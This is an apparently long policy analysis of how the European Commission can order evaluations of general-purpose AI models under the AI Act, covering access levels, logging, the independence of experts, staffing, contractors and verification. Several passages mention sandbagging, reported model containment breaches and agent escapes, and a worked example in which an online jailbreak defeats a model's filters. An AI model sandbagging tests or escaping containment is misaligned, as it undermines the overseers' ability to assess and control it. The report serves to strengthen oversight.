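Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported in October that the Commission faced criticism within Europe over the slow pace and the resourcing of AI Act enforcement, and by late November civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. Four months from the first information requests to possible proceedings is not especially slow by the standards of the Digital Services Act. The more worrying delay comes after a case opens, because a developer may release several new models before it ends. The Commission can shorten that delay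 by seeking binding commitments early, and it can keep interim measures ready for a model too dangerous to leave until the case ends.

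## Model evaluations the Commission can order

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission test a general-purpose model when the provider's documents aren't enough to determine how dangerous the model is. The Commission can order the provider to give Commission staff or independent experts access to the model. The implementing regulation of July 2026 contains the detailed rules and also covers proceedings and fines.

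### Two grounds for an evaluation

According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the official text, the AI Office can evaluate a model on either of two grounds:

- Compliance: the Office wants to check whether a provider meets its duties, and the information it has gathered through formal requests is insufficient.
- Systemic risk: the Office wants to investigate an EU-level risk from a model with systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel.

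The AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check compliance, but it has to try an information request first. It can evaluate only the most capable models for systemic risk, but this requires no earlier request, so it would be quicker for a new model with strong hacking capabilities.

When the Scientific Panel alerts the Office to a suspected EU-level risk, Article 90 requires the panel to give its reasons, the facts and a contact point at the provider. It can add information that its members gathered. The panel can also alert the Office to a model that appears to meet the conditions for systemic risk, for example one that a company failed to report. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert and can start an evaluation without one.

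There is no public record of an alert so far. The panel, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs according to Uuk, has influenced enforcement less formally. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members contributed questions to the autumn's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment and say what they had changed as a result. If the AI Office keeps listening to the panel like this, formal alerts may be rare. They would be most useful when the panel and the Office disagree, because the Commission would find it harder to explain later why it had ignored a reasoned warning.

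The Office must then consult the AI Board. The Board has no veto, and Article 92 sets no deadline for its opinion.

### The decision and the provider's duty to comply

The Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. The Commission then adopts a decision that states the legal basis, the purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing access. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, the decision must also specify the technical means, tools and components the provider has to make available.

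The Commission can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. An AI agent attacking a simulated network may query the model thousands of times in one attempt, so a provider could ruin the test just by slowing the connection.

The provider must give access without undue delay and within the deadline, and must ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation. The rules set no minimum or maximum deadline. The provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline expires, and the Commission then considers whether the delay would harm its investigation.

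A company has no special procedure for contesting the terms before it has to comply. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, complained about this in March, according to PPC Land (2026). The company could presumably challenge the decision in the EU courts, but a court case does not normally suspend a Commission decision. Unless a judge ordered a suspension, the company would have to provide access to its model or risk a fine while it waited for a ruling.

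### What each level of access adds

The implementing regulation lists several kinds of access. It does not define or rank them, and the Commission can combine them as it likes. This table puts them roughly in order from shallow to deep:

| Access | What an evaluator can newly learn |
|---|---|
| Queries through an API, the interface that business customers use | How the model answers, how often it succeeds and what it refuses |
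| Internal access | How versions that customers never see behave, such as one without filters |
| Source code | How the filters around the model work, and where they have gaps |
| Weights | What happens inside the model as it answers, and how easily retraining removes its refusals |
| Hosting infrastructure | Who can reach the weights, and how well the company guards them |
| System state | Whether the model acts differently when someone changes its working memory in the middle of a task |
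| Everything employees can use | What the company already knew, for example from alerts and earlier tests |

For a model capable of hacking, internal access is probably the most important step beyond ordinary queries, because refusals in the customer version can hide what the model can do.

Access to the weights helps evaluators deal with sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) cites METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, in which METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging". With the weights, evaluators can study the model's internal calculations for signs that it is holding back, or retrain it to bring out a hidden skill. Neither method is foolproof, but outsiders who can only send queries can't use either.

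Access to the hosting infrastructure would let the AI Office check protections against theft itself instead of relying on the company's description in routine reports. However, BSA, a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, notes that many developers run their models on other companies' cloud platforms and may have no right to give the Commission access (BSA, 2026). BSA wanted the final text to cover only infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, but the Commission did not add this limit. An evaluator may therefore also need the cloud company's agreement.

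The AI Office is still deciding how employee-level access should work. On 27 November it published a *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators work with a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The Office asked how long evaluators should stay, who should settle disputes over what they may see, and when a company may delay publishing their findings. The workshop is not specifically about Article 92, but the answers would also be useful for evaluations the Commission orders.

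Employee-level access would also suit an investigation of incidents like those of July 2026, because an evaluator could not learn from questioning the model how well the company had contained its tests or how staff had responded to alerts.

### Switching off the provider's logs

A developer can normally record every request that reaches its model. The Commission can require the developer to disable any logging that would track an evaluation, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential.

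A provider that could read the Commission's requests could work out what the evaluators were looking for and block those requests before the test ended. The model would then look safe, even though an attacker who phrased the same request differently might still succeed. Uuk supports the power for this reason. The requests might also contain sensitive material, such as the layout of a real electricity company's network that evaluators had copied for a simulation.

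CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, objected that logs are part of the cybersecurity that Article 55 requires, and that switching them off could break other rules, such as those on data protection. BSA was concerned that a developer without logs could not check whether evaluators had used their access only for the stated purpose.

These objections are serious. If a thief stole an evaluator's login while logging was off, the provider might not notice the weights being copied out. Someone has to keep a record of evaluators' access, even if it isn't the provider.

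How much logging the Commission should switch off probably depends on the evaluators' level of access. When evaluators only send queries, there is little to steal, and the Commission has good reason to hide the content of those queries from the developer. When they can reach the weights, the developer should keep recording who connects and what they copy. BSA proposed a jointly agreed logging protocol, which is compatible with the final rules because the Commission may switch off only as much logging as necessary.

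### How the Commission chooses independent experts

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. Normally it publishes a call for expressions of interest, and it can use the responses to build a standing list and choose experts from it later without a new procedure. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or hire experts through public procurement. *AI model providers see EU Commission build 'network of evaluators'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission was already assembling a network from which it might later draw a shortlist.

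The Commission judges an expert's independence by looking at shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and at earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission. It also checks at least the previous 12 months for contracts with the provider whose model is being evaluated or any other provider. Each expert must declare their interests.

The Commission only has to take these contracts into account, so a recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Uuk considers the test too narrow because it leaves out research funding, free computing time and seats on advisory boards. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Uuk accepts that such a strict rule would leave too few AI evaluators for now, so Uuk proposed leniency about past ties until August 2028. Uuk also wanted to stop experts from joining a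 provider for 12 months after their appointment.

The final text has no such ban. This looks like a bigger gap than the flexible look-back, because an expert who hopes to work for OpenAI next year has a reason to judge its model leniently, while one who used to work there at least knows how its systems work.

The Commission must assess experts' security arrangements before appointing them. Experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain appropriate security throughout the appointment. Like public authorities, they must protect the data and delete it when they no longer need it.

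A provider can submit reasoned observations if it thinks an expert lacks the necessary independence or expertise. The Commission may then end the appointment, but only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove this. With a lower standard, a provider could delay every evaluation by objecting to one expert after another.

### A worked example

Suppose an American developer sells European banks a model that finds flaws in software. The AI Office suspects that the model is also very good at attacking networks, but the company offers only the filtered version that its customers use. An evaluation could go like this, with invented numbers:

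1. The Office formally requests the results of the company's own tests without filters. The company sends a two-page summary.
2. The Office decides that the summary is insufficient. It also cites systemic risk as a ground, so that the evaluation can survive if a court rejects the first argument.
3. The Office consults the AI Board, and the Commission chooses two experts.
4. The Commission adopts its decision. It demands the customer version and a version without hacking filters, the model's written reasoning, enough capacity for several hundred runs, and no logging of the content. The company has ten working days.
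5. The company asks for another week and objects to one expert, who recently advised a competitor. The Commission grants the week and replaces the expert.
6. The experts set both versions to attack ten simulated networks. The unfiltered model breaks into eight. The customer version breaks into none, until the experts try a jailbreak they found online, and then it breaks into six.
7. The experts report that the model has strong hacking skills and that its filters are easy to get around.

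With these findings, the Commission could require better safeguards, or accept a binding commitment from the company to fix the filters.

The fourth step would probably cause the biggest dispute, because neither the Act nor the implementing regulation expressly mentions versions without safeguards. Uuk asked the Commission to add them, but it didn't do so in the final text. The company could argue that it has to give access only to the model it sells.

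The Commission would probably win this argument. Filters that stop the model from attempting a task are a constraint that impedes the test, and the provider must give the Commission access to all elements of the model that the evaluation needs. The Code of Practice also generally treats a version with few or no safeguards as the same model.

If the company trained the model itself to refuse, instead of adding a separate filter, a version without refusals might not exist. The Commission could ask for an earlier version from training, or for access to the weights so that its experts could retrain the model. Most companies would presumably rather supply a research version than let outsiders retrain their model, so the threat of requiring access to the weights may be enough to get one.

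If the company still refused, the Commission could fine it but could not take access by force. US law could also block access. Under an export order like the one from June 2026, the company would need a US licence before letting European evaluators use the model, even if the Commission had ordered access.

### Compared with negotiated access

| | Ordered evaluation | Negotiated access |
|---|---|---|
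| Speed | The Commission sets the deadline but must consult the AI Board first | The company decides. ENISA waited about a week for GPT-6 Astra and five months for a Mythos model |
| Depth | Up to weights and employee-level access | Whatever the company agrees to. British testers have received safeguard designs and lists of weaknesses |
| Version tested | The Commission names it in the decision | The company chooses it, and ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1 |
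| Confidentiality | Secrecy rules bind officials and experts, and the company may have to switch off logs | Depends on the agreement, and the company can usually watch the tests |
| Consequences | A fine for refusing access, and possibly required measures after the findings | No legal penalty for refusing, and the company decides what to fix |

The main advantage of an order is that the Commission chooses which version of the model to test. It is less certain that an order saves time. The deadline is ten days, but the Office may need weeks beforehand to gather information, consult the Board and find experts. The testing also takes time, and the rules set no duration for it.

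On paper, an order also gives evaluators deeper access than any agreement the EU is known to have. But a reluctant company will supply only what the decision lists, so evaluators need to know what to ask for. A company that cooperates can point them to weaknesses they would not have thought of. The Commission would therefore do better to negotiate first, with a draft decision ready in case the talks stall.

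### What companies objected to, and what changed

The Commission published the draft implementing regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Industry's strongest objections concerned model weights.

BSA argued that regulators contradict themselves if they tell developers to guard model weights closely and then demand that outsiders get access to them. It warned that governments with weaker security or hostile aims could cite the EU's example to make the same demand. It pointed out that the Code of Practice does not require signatories to give evaluators the weights. In its view, controlled API access, joint testing or a secure environment on the developer's side would fully meet the AI Office's needs.

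Security is a convincing reason not to copy weights to Brussels, but a much weaker reason to stop experts from examining them on the developer's own machines. The regulation doesn't require a copy. BSA's claim that API access can be enough is doubtful, because evaluators who can't look inside a model may miss sandbagging.

To protect trade secrets, BSA wanted the rules to exclude access to source code, which it thought would add little to an evaluation and could help competitors. The Commission kept source code access, which Article 92 explicitly mentions. CCIA Europe worried that one expert might test several competing companies' models and leak what they learned. The final rules don't forbid an expert from testing competitors' models, but they require the Commission to consider the expert's earlier evaluations.

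CCIA Europe also called the access powers disproportionate. It wanted API access to be the normal method and deeper access a last resort. The Commission instead required access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", a less strict standard than the "necessary and proportionate" that AI & Partners had suggested. The difference may be small in practice, because EU courts expect Commission decisions to be proportionate anyway.

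This table compares the main objections with the final text:

| Objection to the draft | Final text |
|---|---|
| Access to weights and source code is too intrusive | Kept |
| "All levels of access granted to employees" is too open-ended | Kept, and the list is now expressly not limited to those levels |
| Evaluators should inspect a model's system state but not modify it | They may still do both |
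| Providers need their logs | The Commission can require them to "disable" logging, where the draft had "disable and remove" |
| Providers can't object to an expert | They can submit reasoned observations |
| A structured dialogue should come before every access request | Still optional |
| 14 days is too short to answer preliminary findings | 21 days, although CCIA Europe wanted at least four weeks |
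| Companies should be able to ask for an oral hearing | No right to one |

Overall, the Commission gave companies somewhat better procedural rights and kept nearly all of its access. That seems a reasonable trade for AI security, since a narrower list would have given companies more chances to argue in court about what evaluators may see. However, the Commission did not adopt Uuk's proposal to publish summaries of its findings, so it could evaluate a model that millions of Europeans use without telling them the result.

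### Whether the Commission has used the power

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Commission had ordered an evaluation. On 11 September, when a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, recall them, but he did not announce a case. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order".

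The European Commission's account of the Scientific Panel's meeting on 23 November also mentions information requests but no evaluation. The panel's members were still discussing the scope of their first work on evaluations and cyber risk. The Commission could have ordered an evaluation secretly, because the rules don't require an announcement. But the AI Office would have had to consult representatives of all the member states, so the news would probably have leaked.

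The Commission's caution is understandable so soon after its powers began. If it finds the latest replies from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, it will have grounds to order a model evaluation to assess compliance.

The Commission would then have to choose the model carefully. To investigate the Hugging Face attack, it would be safer evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol than OpenAI's unreleased research model, which the Act may not cover.

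## Staff, expertise and secure facilities on the EU side

If the Commission orders an evaluation of a model that can break into networks, it needs people who could do the same and a facility where the model can't reach real computers. The AI Office began enforcement in August 2026 with about 70 people in its two most relevant teams, and it buys some of its testing expertise from contractors.

### How many people the EU has

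The published figures count different things:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 145 | Everyone in the AI Office, across six teams |
| 38 | The AI safety team, which deals with the most advanced models |
| 34 | The regulation and compliance team |
| About 35 | People working on enforcement, by SaferAI's estimate |
| 38 | Extra posts the Commission has proposed for enforcement |
| At least 160 | Staff Pour Demain thinks the EU needs by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models |

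Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, attributes the team sizes to a Commission official and the estimate of 35 to Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The estimate is close to the size of the compliance team, so Touzet may have left out the safety team. Excluding that team seems too strict, since any case about hacking would depend on its work. About 70 is a fairer count, although some of these people presumably work on other parts of the Act.

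The safety team is small for its job but has relevant skills. Virkkunen told the European Parliament in June that most of its members have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

Reports differ on the status of the extra posts. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), published by the Associated Press, reported that 38 more people would begin monitoring AI companies. The Commission official described the same number as a proposal that still depends on the 2027 EU budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* also reports that about 40 posts are expected to become available during 2027. The Associated Press probably mistook a plan for a finished expansion, so the AI Office most likely spent its first autumn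 of enforcement without the new staff.

With all 38 posts filled, the two teams would have about 110 people, still 50 short of the target from Pour Demain, an AI policy nonprofit. Christoph notes that the team that enforces the Digital Services Act had a larger staff and years of experience with competition cases. Touzet advises concentrating the available people in the short term on the few providers with the most capable models, which seems sensible.

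ENISA has not said how many of its staff test AI models. In its July action plan, the Commission asked the agency to help write the access blueprint, run a testing platform, publish security guidance, map critical open-source software and prepare Europe's vulnerability database for a large increase in reports, but promised no extra staff for this work.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models and does research. The AI Office has to do both, and also write information requests and prepare fines, so a headcount would not be enough to compare the two.

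### What testing a hacking model requires

In October, Virkkunen said some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly hard to evaluate, and that proper testing takes skilled specialists, experience and time, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для ШІ* (2026).

Security specialists have to build a simulated network realistic enough for a useful test and notice when a model fails only because the setup is broken. Machine-learning engineers have to give the model good tools and enough attempts, or the test will understate what it can do.

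Tests also become too easy as AI models improve. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CEPS, cites Cybench, a set of hacking tasks from Stanford University on which AI agents' success rate rose from 5% to 96% in about two years, not counting Mythos. When nearly every model passes, evaluators need harder tasks, so the EU can't buy one set of tests and keep using it.

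The computing power the EU needs for testing depends on the model. When ENISA tests a closed model such as Mythos 5, the developer's servers do most of the computing. To test an open model, whose weights anyone can download, the tester needs its own chips. The European Commission wants to offer capacity for such tests at its AI Factories, which are publicly funded computing centres.

Testers then need an isolated network, which security people call a cyber range. The British institute learned this the hard way in July.

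EU staff who have access to a developer's model have to protect that access from theft, which requires dedicated computers, a short list of authorised users and a record of every session. If they held the model's weights, they would need much stronger protection, because a developer can cancel a stolen login but can't disable a stolen copy of the weights.

The EU has some of what it needs:

| What a test needs | What the EU has | What it buys or lacks |
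|---|---|---|
| Specialists | The AI safety team and the 60 members of the Scientific Panel | Contractors add expertise, but few people in Europe have tested restricted models |
| Test tasks and software | Some knowledge of what to measure | The AI Office is buying both |
| Computing power | AI Factories, for open models | Closed models still need capacity from the developer |
| Isolated networks | Cyber ranges in some sectors and a platform run by the Joint Research Centre | No dedicated facility for AI Act evaluations before 2027 |
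| Secure handling of access | ENISA's arrangements for Mythos 5, which are not public | Common rules, which the Commission has promised in its blueprint |

The item in the last row may be the easiest to improve. ENISA and Anthropic spent the summer working out how to use Mythos securely, and the AI Office could reuse much of what they agreed.

### What the AI Office buys from contractors

In 2025 the AI Office advertised contracts worth €9,080,000 for technical help with AI safety, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the six lots cover specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI. The sixth is for software to test AI agents.

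For each risk, the contractors hold workshops with the Office to work out how a model could cause harm and at what threshold it becomes dangerous. They then build tests and monitor the risk as models change. The Commission will keep the new tests private, according to AuftragSelect's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. This prevents developers from training their models to pass those specific tests.

A consortium led by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, won the lot on weapons. The other members are SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights, EquiStamp and SecureBio, which is writing the biological tests under a three-year contract (SecureBio, 2026). The consortium will also assess frontier models for the Office, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. There seems to be no comparable announcement about the cyber lot, the most important one for AI security.

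If all six contracts last three years, the Office is spending only about €3 million a year on them, or roughly €500,000 per lot. That might pay for a few good specialists on each risk, but not for continuous testing of every major release.

The British institute also buys expertise, so doing so is not in itself a sign of weakness. In July 2025 it hired a partner for research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities after receiving 18 bids, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. But the institute also runs and publishes its own tests, so its staff can probably tell when a contractor has done poor work. The AI Office does not yet have a public record of such testing.

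Contractors can also complicate a legal case. SaferAI helped organise a July letter urging the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". If the Commission fined a developer partly because of an assessment by the consortium, the developer's lawyers could argue that one of the assessors had campaigned for enforcement. The argument might fail, but the Office could avoid it by having someone else repeat the decisive tests.

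### The action plan on access and testing

In its July action plan, the European Commission acknowledged that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. It plans to set criteria for external evaluators under the Code of Practice and to fund the evaluation capacity due in 2027 through a dedicated call. The plan does not give a size or budget for that capacity.

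The new body is supposed to help developers meet their duties under the Code and also support the AI Office in supervising them. This is awkward because a developer might be paying for tests that the Office later relies on. The Commission says the body will not certify compliance, which helps somewhat. Public funding for the core staff would help more, because the body could then afford to lose a customer.

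In the plan, the Commission also criticises how developers decide who gets access to restricted models. It accepts that there can be safety reasons for limiting access, but objects that companies often don't explain their criteria or selection process. Its promised blueprint would set out European criteria, but developers could ignore them.

The testing platform for cyber defence is more concrete, because the Joint Research Centre already manages a platform that the Commission could upgrade. ENISA would decide who can use it and combine the results. The Commission prefers to adapt existing cyber ranges and wants companies to lend theirs, possibly in return for aggregated findings. Users would pay their own costs and bring their own tools. This would keep the platform cheap for the EU, but a small hospital may not have the money or staff to take part.

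The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges* warns that developers could face several inconsistent access and evaluation processes if the EU's diverge from those of partners such as the United States. This would add paperwork and could cause delays for everyone. The objection is reasonable, but it is a better argument for shared methods than for the EU having no testers. The AI Office could accept a British result when it knows how the testers got it, and assign its own staff to questions that nobody else has studied.

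### Hungary's plan for teams inside the developers

In October Hungary published an informal discussion paper that goes much further than the action plan. It proposes a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who would join developers while they build and test their models. The experts would assess risks and could slow or stop the development of a model they considered dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, promoted the idea at a ministers' meeting in Brussels on 1 December. According to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, he argued that voluntary pledges by developers are not enough.

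Such a team could notice problems, like the escape of OpenAI's agents onto the open internet in late May, long before a company reports them.

The main requirement would be staff. If the EU placed six experts at each of five developers, it would need 30, almost as many as the AI Office's entire compliance team. Most would have to live in California, and all would need enough experience to follow the work of the developers' researchers.

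EU law allows part of this. The Commission can already demand the access that employees have when it evaluates a model under Article 92, but it must first adopt a decision stating the purpose. The article does not provide for a permanent team. A power to stop development would need new law or a contract with the developer, because Article 93 concerns models on the market and the Act exempts research before release.

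Developers would probably accept observers more readily than a veto. Anthropic has already agreed to host outside evaluators, though not necessarily European officials. The US government reportedly wanted its own testers to see new models before Britain's did, so it would be unlikely to welcome EU officials who could halt an American company's training run.

Martino Lena points out that extra experts would still judge models by the developers' own standards. An EU expert at OpenAI could check whether the company had applied its own limit correctly, but would have no agreed basis for a veto. Placing a few observers without a veto seems more realistic, and the AI Office could try this with one willing developer.

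### An AI Office that can test hacking skills itself

CEPS argued in June that the AI Office should be able to evaluate offensive cyber capabilities in-house so that it does not have to rely on developers' claims. With its own testers, the Office could start on an urgent case without waiting for a contractor, and it would not lose their knowledge when a contract ended.

They could also test open models without permission from any company or foreign government. CEPS estimates that open models trail leading closed models by about six months. A good test of a new open model would therefore show European defenders what criminals could already download.

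The law does not need to change, because Article 92 lets the Commission run evaluations itself. Developers have no say in whom it hires. CEPS does not estimate the cost, but twenty specialists at an assumed €150,000 each would cost €3 million a year before computing and equipment, about as much as the Office now spends on all six contracts. The EU can afford that. Finding the specialists is probably harder, because they can earn far more at a developer.

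CEPS presents ENISA's long wait for Mythos as a reason to build this capacity, but ENISA was waiting for permission, which a first-rate laboratory in Brussels would also have needed. For restricted models, the Office needs its own testers and either an agreement with the developer or a formal order. It could then check a company's claims about a model such as Mythos 5. Without an agreement or order, its testers could still do useful work on everything that is already public.

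### Checking what companies report

In November, the nonprofits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain joined two MEPs and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in writing an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, they objected that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They called for the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including claims about computing power and test results.

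Officials could check a company's test results by rerunning a sample of its hacking tests on the same version of the model, with the same tools and number of attempts. If the company reported that the model broke into two of ten networks, but it broke into seven when officials ran the tests, they would have good reason to ask the company about the difference.

Computing power is harder to observe, but officials can check whether the numbers fit together. Suppose a company reports 2.3 × 10^25 operations, and each of its chips usefully performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second:

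1. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 5.75 × 10^10 seconds of work for one chip, or 16 million chip-hours.
2. With 20,000 chips, the training run should have taken about 800 hours, a little over a month.
3. If the company's records show that all the chips were busy on the model for three months, it has probably left something out.

The missing work might have an innocent explanation, such as failed runs, so this check can justify a question but not a fine.

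The Commission can already demand the necessary records under Article 91, and it can order an evaluation if those records are insufficient. It is less clear whether the Commission could inspect the data centre where a company trained a model, because Article 92 covers access to the model. Companies would probably tolerate spot checks better than a permanent EU team. Spot checks would also cost less than Hungary's plan, since officials could choose a few important claims to check each year.

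This makes verification the best place to start. It would give the AI Office's staff practice on real cases, and companies would have to take more care with their reports if they didn't know which numbers officials would check. But verification can't reveal a danger that the company never tested for. To find those dangers, the Office would need in-house testers who can design their own attacks.

### Testers who come to depend on the companies

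An expert who works inside an AI developer depends on it for almost everything, from explanations of its internal tools to a pass for the building. After a year of friendly relations with the staff, the expert may find it hard to write that a colleague's safety test was careless. The developer can also hinder a critic without breaking any rule, for example by answering questions slowly.

Career prospects add to the problem because embedded experts would meet possible future employers every day. Officials have already left the British government for OpenAI, Axios reported. The risk also applies to contractors, who may hope to sell tests to the developers they assess, and to any engineers a developer lends to the EU.

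The EU could reduce this dependence by paying embedded experts itself, having them report directly to Brussels, and moving them to another developer after a year or so. However, each expert would then leave just as they began to understand the company's systems. Assigning experts in pairs with overlapping terms would preserve some of that knowledge.

It could also bar them from joining the host company for a year after they leave. The Commission did not impose such a ban on the independent experts it appoints for evaluations, and a ban would put off some good candidates. But the case for one is stronger here because an embedded expert would spend far longer inside one company. Paying experts during the ban would make it easier to accept.
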